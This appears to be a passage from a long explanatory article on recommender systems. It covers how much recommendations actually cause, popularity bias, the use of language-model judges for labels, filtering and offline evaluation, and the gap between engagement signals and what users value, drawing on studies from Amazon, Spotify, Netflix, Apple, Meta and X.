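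The pairwise loss is a smooth version of this count, so it also treats a swap between two nearly equal phones like a swap between a phone and a book. For a customer interested in drinks, replacing phone 1 with the beer raises the probability of a click from 1% to 10%. A team could give more weight to pairs whose rewards differ more, but it would then need the reward estimates that the proxy was meant to avoid.

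### How much people would have found anyway

A McKinsey report attributed 35% of Amazon's sales to recommendations. In the University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?*, Kumar calls such estimates "hard to believe". Shops recommend products that people view or buy together, which means many customers already know about those products or could easily find them.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, measured the effect of Amazon's recommendations from outside the company, using nine months of browsing records (September 2013 to May 2014) from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar. About 30% of visits to product pages came from clicks on recommendations. They called a click a "convenience" click if the user would have reached the product some other way.

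To separate the two kinds of click, they looked for sudden jumps in traffic to one product, such as a book whose author had appeared on television. If direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed flat, the new visitors probably had no existing interest in those products, so any extra clicks on them were due to the recommendation. A jump had to be at least five times the product's usual traffic. They found 4,774 such jumps across 4,126 products and kept about 90%, in which direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump.

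Suppose the camping shop's tent page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. A television programme features the tent, and daily visits rise to 1,100 and clicks to 42. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, a causal click rate of 3%. On a normal day, recommendations would therefore cause about 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 would be convenience clicks. In the Amazon data, the causal click rate was also about 3%, and at least 75% of clicks would likely have happened anyway.

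The method's main weakness is that people who arrive during a jump may not behave like ordinary visitors. If they come out of curiosity and leave quickly, the method underestimates the effect of recommendations on everyone else. Sharma and colleagues found that these visitors were, if anything, more interested in the product's category than usual, and excluding the Christmas season did not change the result. But the products were more popular than average, and ebooks were overrepresented. Requiring steadier direct traffic also tended to select products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimated causal share.

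Sharma, Hofman and Watts reused the data in their next study, *Split-Door Criterion* (2016), which did not need sudden jumps. The method divides visits to a recommended product into clicks on the recommendation and direct visits, then looks for 15-day periods in which direct visits are statistically unrelated to traffic on the page showing the recommendation. In those periods, shared demand should not be driving visits to both products, so the observed click rate should equal the causal rate. Of about 114,000 combinations of product pair and period, more than 7,000 passed the test. The causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with a simple click rate of 9.6% across all pairs. Depending on the product category, 50% to 80% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendation.

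Fifteen daily figures are weak evidence that two things are unrelated, so some pairs will pass by chance. Sharma and colleagues estimated that with a looser test, about a fifth of the accepted cases would be invalid. The method also requires that anyone already interested in the recommended product has some chance of visiting it directly. If they all click on the recommendation because it is easier, direct traffic will stay flat and the method will count their clicks as causal. The earlier study has the same problem, which would make both estimates of the share of convenience clicks too low.

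Both studies describe a single non-personalised list on Amazon, "Customers who bought this also bought", as it was more than a decade ago. They measured page visits and had no data on purchases. A convenience click can also help the user by saving her a search.

Kumar and Hosanagar used a randomised experiment on a fashion retailer's site. For nine weeks in 2015, about 435,000 sessions included recommendations and a similar number did not. After viewing a product, shoppers without recommendations viewed the items that the site would have recommended at about two-thirds of the rate of shoppers who saw the recommendations, and spent about 85% as much on those items. This suggests that most of the views and spending would have happened anyway.

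The recommendations still raised combined sales of the original and recommended products by 11%. Sales of the original product fell by 1.9% per page view because some shoppers bought a substitute. But sales of the substitutes rose by 9%, and people viewed more products.

### Training on holdback data

Companies can now train models on this kind of experiment. Many already have a *holdback group*, a small random sample of cases in which the system withholds a recommendation it would otherwise show. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used Spotify's holdback data to extend the model that chooses recommendations for part of the app's home page. The original model predicted only how likely a user was to stream something after seeing it recommended. The new one also predicts how likely the user is to stream it without the recommendation.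 Each prediction has its own output layer and training data, but the two share other layers, which are trained on both sets of data.

Subtracting the second prediction from the first should give the incremental effect, but Spotify measures the two outcomes over different periods. It credits a recommendation only with streams in the following minutes or hours, but follows the holdback group for two days because people take longer to find music on their own. Suppose 10% of users stream an album within an hour of seeing it recommended, and 12% of the holdback group stream it within two days. Subtraction gives an effect of minus two points, even if the recommendation raises two-day streaming to 20%. Measuring both groups over two days would solve this, but it would also count more streams unrelated to the recommendation. The two sets of records also differ because about 30% of the recommendations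 Spotify's servers send have no matching record of being displayed on the user's device.

Vlontzos and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. The system shows an item only if $\hat p_1 \ge \theta_1$ and $\hat p_0 \le \theta_0$, where $\hat p_1$ is the predicted probability that the user streams the item if it is recommended and $\hat p_0$ is the predicted probability if it is not. With $\theta_1 = 1\%$ and $\theta_0 = 10\%$, the camping shop would reject the gas canister and keep the groundsheet and the dry bag. The rule filters out clearly wasted recommendations but does not rank the remaining items by incremental effect.

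In a two-week A/B test on millions of users, adding the second threshold cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to 0.21%. Spotify could therefore drop these recommendations with little or no loss, but the test did not show that using the freed space for something else increased listening.

The Spotify team's results do not show that about 93% of the original recommendations were already incremental, as the team infers. The size of the cut depends on $\theta_0$, which the team set to meet a target for reducing recommendations, and a stricter threshold would have removed more. Many of the remaining recommendations also went to people who might have streamed the item anyway, so they were only partly incremental. The 93% figure therefore does not contradict the Amazon results.

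LinkedIn directly optimises estimated incremental effects when it chooses which marketing messages to show in its feed. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina et al., 2026) reports that the new system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.20% in an A/B test. The *p*-value was 0.041, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 14%. The system also explores uncertain options and allocates messages under shared limits, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from predicting incremental effects.

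A recommender can do fairly well at finding people whom it will influence without training on that goal. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared how likely Netflix users were to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. They divided the gap into three parts:

- 51.3% arose because Netflix recommended titles to people who were already more likely to watch them.
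- 6.8% was the effect that a recommendation would have on an average user.
- 41.9% arose because the people Netflix chose responded more strongly than average.

Nearly half of the gap was therefore incremental. These figures come from a statistical model of two million users. After accounting for what Netflix knew about each user and title, the model treats the remaining variation in recommendations as random. Its predictions correlated well (0.86) with the results of a separate randomised experiment. In a simulation of simple matrix factorisation, the three parts were roughly equal, so this older method was worse at identifying the users who would respond most.

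### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items because it has more data about them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can arise even when every user's tastes differ. If the system has too little data to tell that a user would prefer a lesser-known film, it recommends a hit instead, and the user may then watch the hit or nothing at all.

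Dividing by popularity reduces this bias but makes the score more sensitive to chance. If a product has only two buyers and both happen to own the tent, its lift is 100, well above the groundsheet's 40. Its cosine is only 0.014, which is one reason to prefer cosine for rare products.

Cheng tested another remedy on Alibaba shopping records, giving popularity its own term in the score so that the item vectors did not have to represent it. This removed 98.6% of the popularity pattern shared by all users' learned scores. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting held-out choices, and accuracy traded off against how much of the catalogue the system recommended. Observed popularity partly reflects what earlier systems showed, but it also reflects real preferences, so removing all of it would discard useful information.

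Better algorithms can reduce popularity bias even when they aren't designed to. Aridor and colleagues analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity, but recommendations and viewing shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. The sum of the squared shares of all titles, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

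Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, so the less popular recommendations were not simply worse. But the least popular half of the catalogue gained little, probably because those titles still had too little data and too few potential viewers. The experiment tested many changes together, so it cannot show which of them shifted viewing away from the hits.

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back to matrix factorisation would increase the concentration of Netflix viewing by 37.5%, almost as much as the 42.5% increase from showing everyone the same list of hits.

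### What similarity is still good for

Similarity can miss the best recommendation, as the dry bag example shows, but it usually captures much of the value of recommendations. In the same simulations, engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended only hits, and by 4% if it used matrix factorisation, which learns only from who watched what. Matrix factorisation therefore achieved about three-quarters of the current system's advantage over random recommendations. At the fashion retailer, Kumar and Hosanagar found that the gains came from showing related products, not from greater exposure alone.

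Similarity based on descriptions is particularly useful for new items. A sleeping bag that arrived this morning has no buyers, so its co-occurrence with every other product is zero. The shop can instead build a vector from the bag's brand, temperature rating and description, or ask a language model to judge how well it suits a customer.

Zielnicki and colleagues tested this idea on existing Netflix titles, using vectors built from human tags and details such as cast and genre. A model with these vectors explained 65% of the variation in how viewers switched between titles in an experiment, compared with 73% for vectors learned from viewing. Wei and colleagues also use product attributes to score products missing from their model's training data, though their live test did not measure the accuracy of those scores separately.

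Similarity also suits retrieval, because putting a book above a phone matters much less if the ranking model can reverse the order. Khrylchenko and colleagues judge their retrieval model by recall, the share of the items a user engages with the next day that were among the model's top 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. They report that improving recall at 100 or 1,000 candidates leads to measurable gains in the rest of the system.

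But recall gives full credit for items users would have found on their own, and none for items they would have liked but never came across. With a lift of 0.1, the dry bag would be unlikely to make even a long list of candidates for tent buyers, so a ranking model trained to predict incremental effect would probably never score it. The camping shop could avoid this by reserving some places for products chosen at random or from other categories. It would then have records of how tent buyers respond to dry bags.

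## Scores from language-model judgements

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade how well an item suits a user or query. It can grade new items, such as the sleeping bag.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt. It contains the user's history, a description of one candidate item, and a rubric that defines a match. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, then returns 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. Language models tend to approve too many items, so the prompt requires rejection unless "the evidence is undeniable".

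For the camping shop, the history might list a two-person tent, a head torch and walking boots. If the candidate is the new sleeping bag, the model would probably return 1, with the explanation that someone with a tent needs something to sleep in. Other judges choose from several grades, return a number between 0 and 1, or pick the better of two slates.

Teams use these grades in three ways, and mistakes do different damage in each:

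| Use of the grade | What it does | Damage from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | Teaches a ranking model which items to place higher | Random mistakes largely average out, but the ranking model learns any consistent bias |
| Filter | Decides whether users can see an item | A wrong approval reaches users, and a wrong rejection removes something useful |
| Offline metric | Compares recommender policies before a live test | A bias towards the items that one policy favours can eliminate the better policy |

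### Training labels for App Store search

Apple trains the ranking model for App Store search on clicks and downloads, and on human experts' grades of how well an app fits a query. Clicks and downloads are plentiful, but the grades are scarce and expensive. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple used a language model to produce millions more grades.

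They first compared three judges with expert grades that none of the models had trained on. They scored each judge by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect judge. A general model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.382, and one with 3 billion scored 0.287. After training on the experts' past grades, the smaller model scored 0.800. Training on Apple's own standard evidently worked much better than putting a few examples in a prompt, though even the best judge made many mistakes.

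Apple then added the new labels to the ranking model's training data. The offline metric was NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best items are near the top. For the first result, NDCG rose from 0.867 to 0.868 when measured against expert grades, and from 0.646 to 0.652 when measured against clicks and downloads. The gain was larger in predicting behaviour, which the new labels do not measure directly.

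In a worldwide A/B test of App Store search, the conversion rate (the share of search sessions with at least one download) rose by a statistically significant 0.24%. It rose in 89% of national storefronts. Both groups used the same kind of ranking model, but only one group's model was trained on labels from the language-model judge, so the test is good evidence that such labels can improve a live system. It is weaker evidence about user value, since people may soon delete the apps they download. Search is also an easier task for a judge than choosing products for a home page, because users state what they want in the query.

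### Filters at Netflix and Meta

Netflix tested short messages that explain a recommendation by comparing the title with something the member has already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to check. One language model writes each explanation, and three judges each check it against one mandatory criterion. If a judge rejects it, the writing model receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. Netflix drops the explanation if it still fails. More than 75% of the explanations passed.

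The team developed the judges on about 900 explanations that people had labelled, slightly more than half of them bad. For each criterion, a language model repeatedly revised the rubric in response to the judge's mistakes, and the team kept the version with the highest score:

$$s = 3\,\text{Spec} + \text{Rec} + \text{RA}$$

Spec is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, and Rec is the share of good ones that it passes. RA is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the human labeller. Spec has triple weight because a bad explanation that passes reaches members, while Netflix can rewrite or drop a good one that fails.

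Retries give bad explanations more chances to pass. Suppose a judge passes one bad explanation in ten, its mistakes are independent, and every rewrite is still bad. The chance that at least one of the four versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The real figure depends on how often rewriting fixes the problem.

During the live test, people also checked about 300 explanations a week. At least three raters labelled each one. The judge was measured against the majority label, and its scores could be no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The judge met this standard every week. But the standard loosens when raters disagree, and reviewers still found problems that the scores could miss, such as explanations that compared stand-up specials with the same tags but from very different cultural contexts.

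Netflix ran the A/B test for five weeks on tens of millions of members who used its mobile app. Explanations raised viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. The control group saw no explanations, so the test measured the combined effect of the explanations and the judges. Isolating the judges' effect would have required a third group that saw unchecked explanations. Kong and colleagues call agreement with human labels "necessary" but not "sufficient" for explanations to benefit users.

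A strict filter also rejects much suitable material. Meta's social network Threads lets people ask for "more NBA news" or "less politics" in their feed, and a judge grades posts as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to the request. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked human raters to check a filter that would admit only posts graded relevant. The raters found 84 of the 89 admitted posts relevant (94.4%) and the other five partially relevant, but the filter rejected another 92 posts that the raters considered relevant.

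Meta had deliberately included many low-graded posts in this sample, which exaggerates the loss. After weighting each grade by its frequency in Meta's logs, the filter would keep roughly three-quarters of the relevant posts. The human labels used as the standard were also uncertain, because two raters gave the same label only 68% of the time. Adjusting for each rater's strictness lowered the estimated precision from 94% to 88%.

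### Comparing recommenders offline

Netflix also tested a judge as a replacement for the model that scores home-page recommendations offline. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, gave language models a member's viewing history, details such as the time and device, and one row of recommended titles. The models had to predict whether the member would play something from the row or skip it. Half the cases in the test data were plays, but the untrained judge, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, predicted three plays for every skip. Other prompts produced very different biases:

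| Prompt | Predicted plays per skip | Share predicted as plays |
|---|---|---|
| Will the member play something? | 3.01 | 75% |
| Will the member skip the row? | 20.08 | 95% |
| Give a short reason, then predict play or skip | 0.79 | 44% |
| Give a short reason, with the question framed around skipping | 0.34 | 25% |
| Analyse viewing habits, then predict | 34.23 | 97% |

A positive bias may raise all recommenders' scores equally, which would leave their order unchanged. But a judge that predicts a play 97% of the time can barely distinguish one row from another.

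Prediction is difficult partly because the same history can support opposite outcomes. Ziabari and colleagues had a capable language model argue for both outcomes in each of 1,246 cases, then removed every case in which either argument contained a factual error, leaving 960. One argument might cite the light-hearted films a member had watched recently, and the other might cite her longer history of intense dramas. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge's prediction is right.

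Training on real behaviour removed most of the bias. The team first trained the judge on correct outcomes with supporting reasons, then trained it to prefer the argument for what the member did over the argument for the opposite. The final judge predicted 1.05 plays per skip. Its F1 score, averaged over plays and skips, was 32% higher than the untrained judge's and matched that of Netflix's production model. The production model relies on many features that engineers build and maintain by hand, so the judge could save them work without being more accurate. But Ziabari and colleagues tested both models against logged plays and skips, not A/B test results. They also counted a row as skipped if the member played something from a lower row, which assumes that she noticed the skipped row.

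Que and colleagues had better results with an untrained judge. The usual offline test hides some of a user's past choices and checks whether the recommender ranks them highly, so the recommender gets no credit for good items that the old system never showed. Que and colleagues used two datasets that avoid this problem. In one, about 1,400 people had responded to each of 3,300 videos. In the other, 290 shoppers had each rated 16 randomly chosen coats.

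The researchers ranked fewer than ten recommenders by how many of their top recommendations the language-model judge approved, then compared this order with the one based on the fuller data. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the top 20 videos, the judge's correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.26 for the usual offline test. For coats, it was 0.93 for the top three recommendations and 0.38 for the top ten, compared with 0.24 and −0.17 for the usual test. A judge can therefore improve on a poor offline metric, although the exact figures are unreliable because the comparison included so few recommenders.

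### Predicting the results of A/B tests

Some teams have language models act as users. A simulated user browses recommendations, clicks on items and decides when to leave, and the team measures its behaviour as it would in an A/B test. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which page follows each action. They then trained it to explain why a real person's choice suited that person better than alternatives the model rated plausible. On a dataset of online shopping sessions, the best version matched the person's exact next action 53% of the time, compared with 24% for the best earlier simulator.

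The team also simulated 55 past A/B experiments from a food recommendation platform and compared the average number of pages that simulated and real users visited. The two averages were positively correlated, and AlignUSER did significantly better than earlier simulators. This is more direct evidence than agreement with logged clicks, because the comparison uses real experiments. But a simulator can achieve a good rank correlation by getting the large differences right, while mature recommenders often differ by a fraction of a percent. Page visits are also an ambiguous goal for a food platform, since people who cannot find anything they want to eat may visit more pages. Bougie and colleagues recommend using simulated users to complement human feedback, not replace it.

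Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, asked language-model judges to choose between slates from six recommenders. Such judges may favour the slate that comes first in the prompt, or declare too many ties. The study therefore collected six votes for each comparison, reversed the order of the slates for half of the votes, and did not allow ties in individual votes.

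The researchers compared the resulting ranking with three reference rankings that weighted accuracy and diversity differently. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The judge's values were 0.00, 0.40 and 0.40, and none was statistically significant. Ignoring ties, 0.40 means about 70% of the pairs were in the same order as in the reference ranking, and 0.00 is no better than chance. The reference rankings came from formulas applied to logged data, so the study did not show whether judges can predict live results.

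Two methods that estimate a policy's performance by reweighting logged responses gave values of 0.80 and 1.00 when the reference ranking emphasised accuracy, but −0.40 and −0.20 when it emphasised diversity. Bonin and colleagues count the language-model judge's steadier results as an advantage, and propose using the judge only to choose which candidates to test live. However, a team that cared mainly about accuracy would have done much better with either reweighting method.

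### How a useless judge can score 76%

A pre-registered study outside recommendation shows how easily people can overestimate a judge's accuracy. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested whether language models could predict the winner of an A/B test from screenshots of the two web page versions. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, but published mostly negative results.

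The tests came from a marketing agency's catalogue. The changed page won 257 of the 337 tests with a recorded winner, so a judge that always picked the changed page would be right 76% of the time without looking at the screenshots. Dooskin estimates that this rule would score about 75 to 85% on such catalogues, because teams test changes they expect to succeed and agencies showcase their successes.

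Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tests that the judge gets right. The expected share $p_e$ is what it would get right by chance, given how often it picks each version and how often each version wins. Suppose a second judge picks the original page 80 times and is right in 40 of those cases. The two judges have the same accuracy but very different kappas:

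| | Always picks the changed page | Sometimes picks the original |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the changed page won | 257 of 257 | 217 of 257 |
| Correct when the original won | 0 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy expected by chance | 76% | 64% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.34 |

The catalogue's base rate of improvements also differs greatly from the rate in everyday practice. Dooskin cites evidence that only 10 to 20% of changes improve the main metric at companies with mature testing programmes. If 15 of the next 100 changes are improvements, the judge that always picks the changed page will recommend all 100 and be wrong about 85. A recommender team could make the same mistake if it validated a judge only on changes it had launched, since most of those would have done well in their tests.

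The actual judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.14 on 330 tests, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.25. But 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without statistically significant results. On the significant results alone, kappa was 0.11 and the interval included zero.

The judge was also unreliable when all its votes agreed. In a separate group of 33 such tests, it was right 25 times, whereas always picking the changed page would have been right 31 times. Using more judges did not help much. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with each other (kappas of 0.74 and 0.88) but only weakly with the test results (around 0.2). Their judgements seemed to rest on shared assumptions about what makes a good page. Fifteen human specialists did no better than chance, so screenshots may contain too little information. Recommender judges usually have the user's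 history, but agreement between them could be just as misleading.

### Why a good grade may not mean a good recommendation

An LLM judge grades how relevant an item seems. Unless a team trains the judge on experimental results, it has no information about the effect of showing the item. For someone who has bought a tent, it would probably approve the gas canister and the groundsheet and might well reject the dry bag, even though showing the dry bag brought the most extra sales in the earlier example.

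The shop could ask the model whether the customer would buy the item without the recommendation, but the answer would be a guess. The shop could instead train the judge on data from a holdback group. Netflix's trained judge learned only from rows that members had presumably seen, so its predictions do not separate the effect of a recommendation from existing demand.

Grades also depend on the details of the prompt and scale. At The Walt Disney Company, language-model judges reviewed about 200,000 sessions on two streaming platforms and classified 19.5% as bad on one and 4.1% on the other. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026), in *AURA*, warn against concluding that the first platform has the worse recommender, because the two judges had different prompts and calibration, and the team changed one prompt partway through. Judging cost about a third of a cent per session or less, so a company can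 easily collect many grades that it cannot compare.

A system's apparent quality also depends on the pass mark. Meta compared two ways of finding posts for a request, each with 20 places to fill, and had its judge score every post from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of 0.8, the full system found 7.7 good posts and the simpler one found 6.6. With a pass mark of 1.0, they found 5.0 and 4.0. The full system kept its lead of about one post, but its count of good posts fell by more than a third. Human reviewers checked the judge's three grades but not these numerical scores. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a team has to validate the model, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold together.

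Using the same judge for training and evaluation can hide the judge's mistakes. Suppose the camping shop's judge overrates products with long descriptions. A ranking model trained on its grades will promote those products, and the judge will then give the new recommendations higher grades. Optimisation can make the problem worse, because a generator trained against a judge can learn to exploit its errors.

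Apple reduced this risk by evaluating its ranking model on expert grades that it had not used to develop the judge, and then running a live test. Using a second language model for evaluation may not be enough if it shares the judge's biases. Netflix used a model from the same family as its judge to check whether the judge's reasons matched those of human labellers, so the team also asked people to review 300 of these checks. The reviewers agreed with the model in 98.6% of cases.

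### Rare queries and new users

Even an imperfect judge can be useful when there is little behavioural data. Suppose 5% of people who search for a product click on it. After 100,000 showings, the standard error of the observed click rate is about 0.07 percentage points, so the shop has little need for a judge's estimate. After ten showings, it is about 7 points, so the clicks provide almost no information and a judge that is right most of the time can add a lot.

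The App Store results fit this explanation, because conversion rose most for the rarest queries. Christakopoulou and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the lack of reliable click and download data for those queries.

A shortage of information about the user is harder to overcome. When Que and colleagues kept only 10% of each shopper's history in the coat dataset, the judge had one or two items per shopper to work from. The correlation between its NDCG scores for the recommenders and those from the fuller data fell from 0.86 to −0.35. The camping shop's judge could grade the new sleeping bag for a regular customer, or for a stranger who searches for "winter sleeping bag", but it would have almost no information about a first-time visitor to the home page.

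## Clicks and watch time compared with what users value

Social networks and video services record enough behaviour to predict how a user will respond to almost any post, such as by clicking on it, liking it or watching it to the end. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by these predictions. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that a broader goal, such as keeping users entertained, does not determine which post to show a particular person at a particular moment.

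### How a feed turns predictions into one score

The usual score for showing item $i$ to user $u$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a\, P(a \mid u, i)$$

Here $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. xAI's *X algorithm* (2026), the published code for the social network X (formerly Twitter), uses this formula. The actions include watching a video, lingering on a post, sharing it and following its author, according to a guide to the code on Mintlify. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

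Suppose the camping shop adds a feed of customers' videos to its app. One video shows how to pitch a tent in high wind. In another, two campers argue about campfires in national parks. The shop weights a like at 1 and a full watch at 0.5, and is deciding how much weight to give a reply.

| | Tent tutorial | Campfire argument |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a full watch | 30% | 20% |
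| Probability of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score if a reply has weight 5 | 0.275 | 0.240 |
| Score if a reply has weight 10 | 0.300 | 0.340 |

The order reverses when the weight on replies passes about 7.3, although the predictions stay the same. Real weights can be far more lopsided. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, or 54 likes, in an earlier version of the code that Twitter published in 2023. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of up to 27 likes. With either weight, a post that starts arguments can outrank one that many more people like.

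Platforms have no agreed method for choosing the weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Many platforms would like the weights that maximise long-term *retention*, or how reliably users come back. Retention experiments must be large and long, so a team can try only a few combinations of weights. Records of past behaviour give more precise estimates, but these can be biased because people who reply a lot differ from other users in ways the platform cannot fully measure. As a rule of thumb, participants thought that actions requiring more time, effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, deserved more weight.

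### Why behaviour can misstate value

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices *revealed preferences* and those people report *stated preferences*. User value, meaning a person's considered judgement, is usually closer to stated preferences, although people can answer surveys carelessly or give answers that make them look good.

Some behaviour involves hardly any judgement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered choices because they are more frequent and more consistent from person to person. A system that optimises predicted behaviour will therefore favour posts that provoke such reactions. More data would reduce random noise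 in clicks, but data with the same excess of quick reactions would only make the system better at predicting impulses. Lerman offers this as a framework, without new data.

Another weakness of clicks is that users click on a headline before reading the article. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking score for a random group of users. The terms that penalised clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the biggest impact. After a month, users in this group were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. In 2012, YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

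Watch time is a better signal than clicks because the user has seen some of the video, but it still doesn't measure benefits outside the app. A user who learns how to mend a tent pole from a 20-second clip may close the app and go camping. She will have far less recorded watch time than someone who spends half an hour on a video of a campfire argument and regrets it.

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily Meta survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests from behaviour had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong by the users' own account.

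### A model in which users always choose well

Engagement can mislead a platform even if users never act on impulse, because a choice shows which option someone preferred but not by how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

On each visit, the platform shows a user two items. She picks one of them or an outside option, such as closing the app. Items are either popular or niche, and the value of an item to her is

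$$u_i = V_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $V_i$ depends on the type of item and $\epsilon_i$ is a random element that varies by item and visit. She always picks the option with the highest value. The outside option has $V = 0$. Popular items have the same positive $V$ for everyone. Niche items have $V = (1-p)/p$ for a fraction $p$ of users, the fans, and $V = -1$ for the rest, so their average over all users is zero. The platform knows these numbers but does not know who the fans are.

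With a standard assumption about the random element, the probability that the user picks one of the two items and the expected value of her choice are

$$P(\text{engage}) = \frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}, \qquad E[\text{utility}] = \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right)$$

In the camping feed, suppose general camping videos have $V = 1$ and one user in 200 is a fan of caving videos. For that user, a caving video has $V = 199$.

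| Slate and user | Chance of watching something | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two camping videos, any user | 84% | 1.86 |
| One camping and one caving video, not a fan | 76% | 1.41 |
| One camping and one caving video, fan | Nearly 100% | 199 |

A caving fan gains a great deal from the mixed slate, but her chance of watching something can rise by only 16 percentage points, while the chance for each of the other 199 users falls by about 9 points. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, which also prevents it from finding out who the fans are.

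Their remedy starts every user on a mixed slate and, after each choice, updates the estimated probability that she is a fan. If the estimate falls below its starting value, the platform switches to two popular items. Fans pick the niche item almost every time, so one visit without that choice triggers the switch, and most users see the mixed slate only once.

The next table compares this policy with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans become extremely rare. The discount factor $\delta$ sets how much weight the platform gives to later visits. At 0.99, each visit counts 1% less than the one before.

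| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The 53% gain depends heavily on how much the fans value niche items. The model keeps the average value at zero by making each fan's value grow as fans become rarer, so a tiny minority always accounts for the whole gain and everyone else loses slightly. If the caving fans valued the videos at 5 instead of 199, total utility would rise by at most about 1%.

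The conflict with engagement also disappears if fans are a little more common. By the model's formulas, a platform with a discount factor of 0.99 gains engagement from the mixed slate once more than about 0.6% of users are fans, because fans keep watching something at every visit. A two-week A/B test could easily miss this gain. If each user visited once a day, the mixed slate would appear to reduce engagement unless more than about 4% of users were fans.

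Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler policy for a platform that knows nothing about the distribution of tastes. The policy shows mixed slates for a fixed number of visits, then only the type the user chose more often. With a smoother range of tastes, engagement and utility conflicted only when strong fans were rare, and a patient platform again gave up very little engagement for a large gain in utility. The model leaves out boredom, changing tastes and inconsistent preferences. Impulsive clicks would probably make engagement a worse guide to utility than the model suggests.

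### What users of Twitter and X said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 US Twitter users about posts from their own feeds in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers used Twitter's API to get the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed they came from, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

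Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked posts slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the engagement-ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement ranking selected angrier political posts (by 0.75 standard deviations). Across all topics, it made readers feel angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) but also happier (by 0.12).

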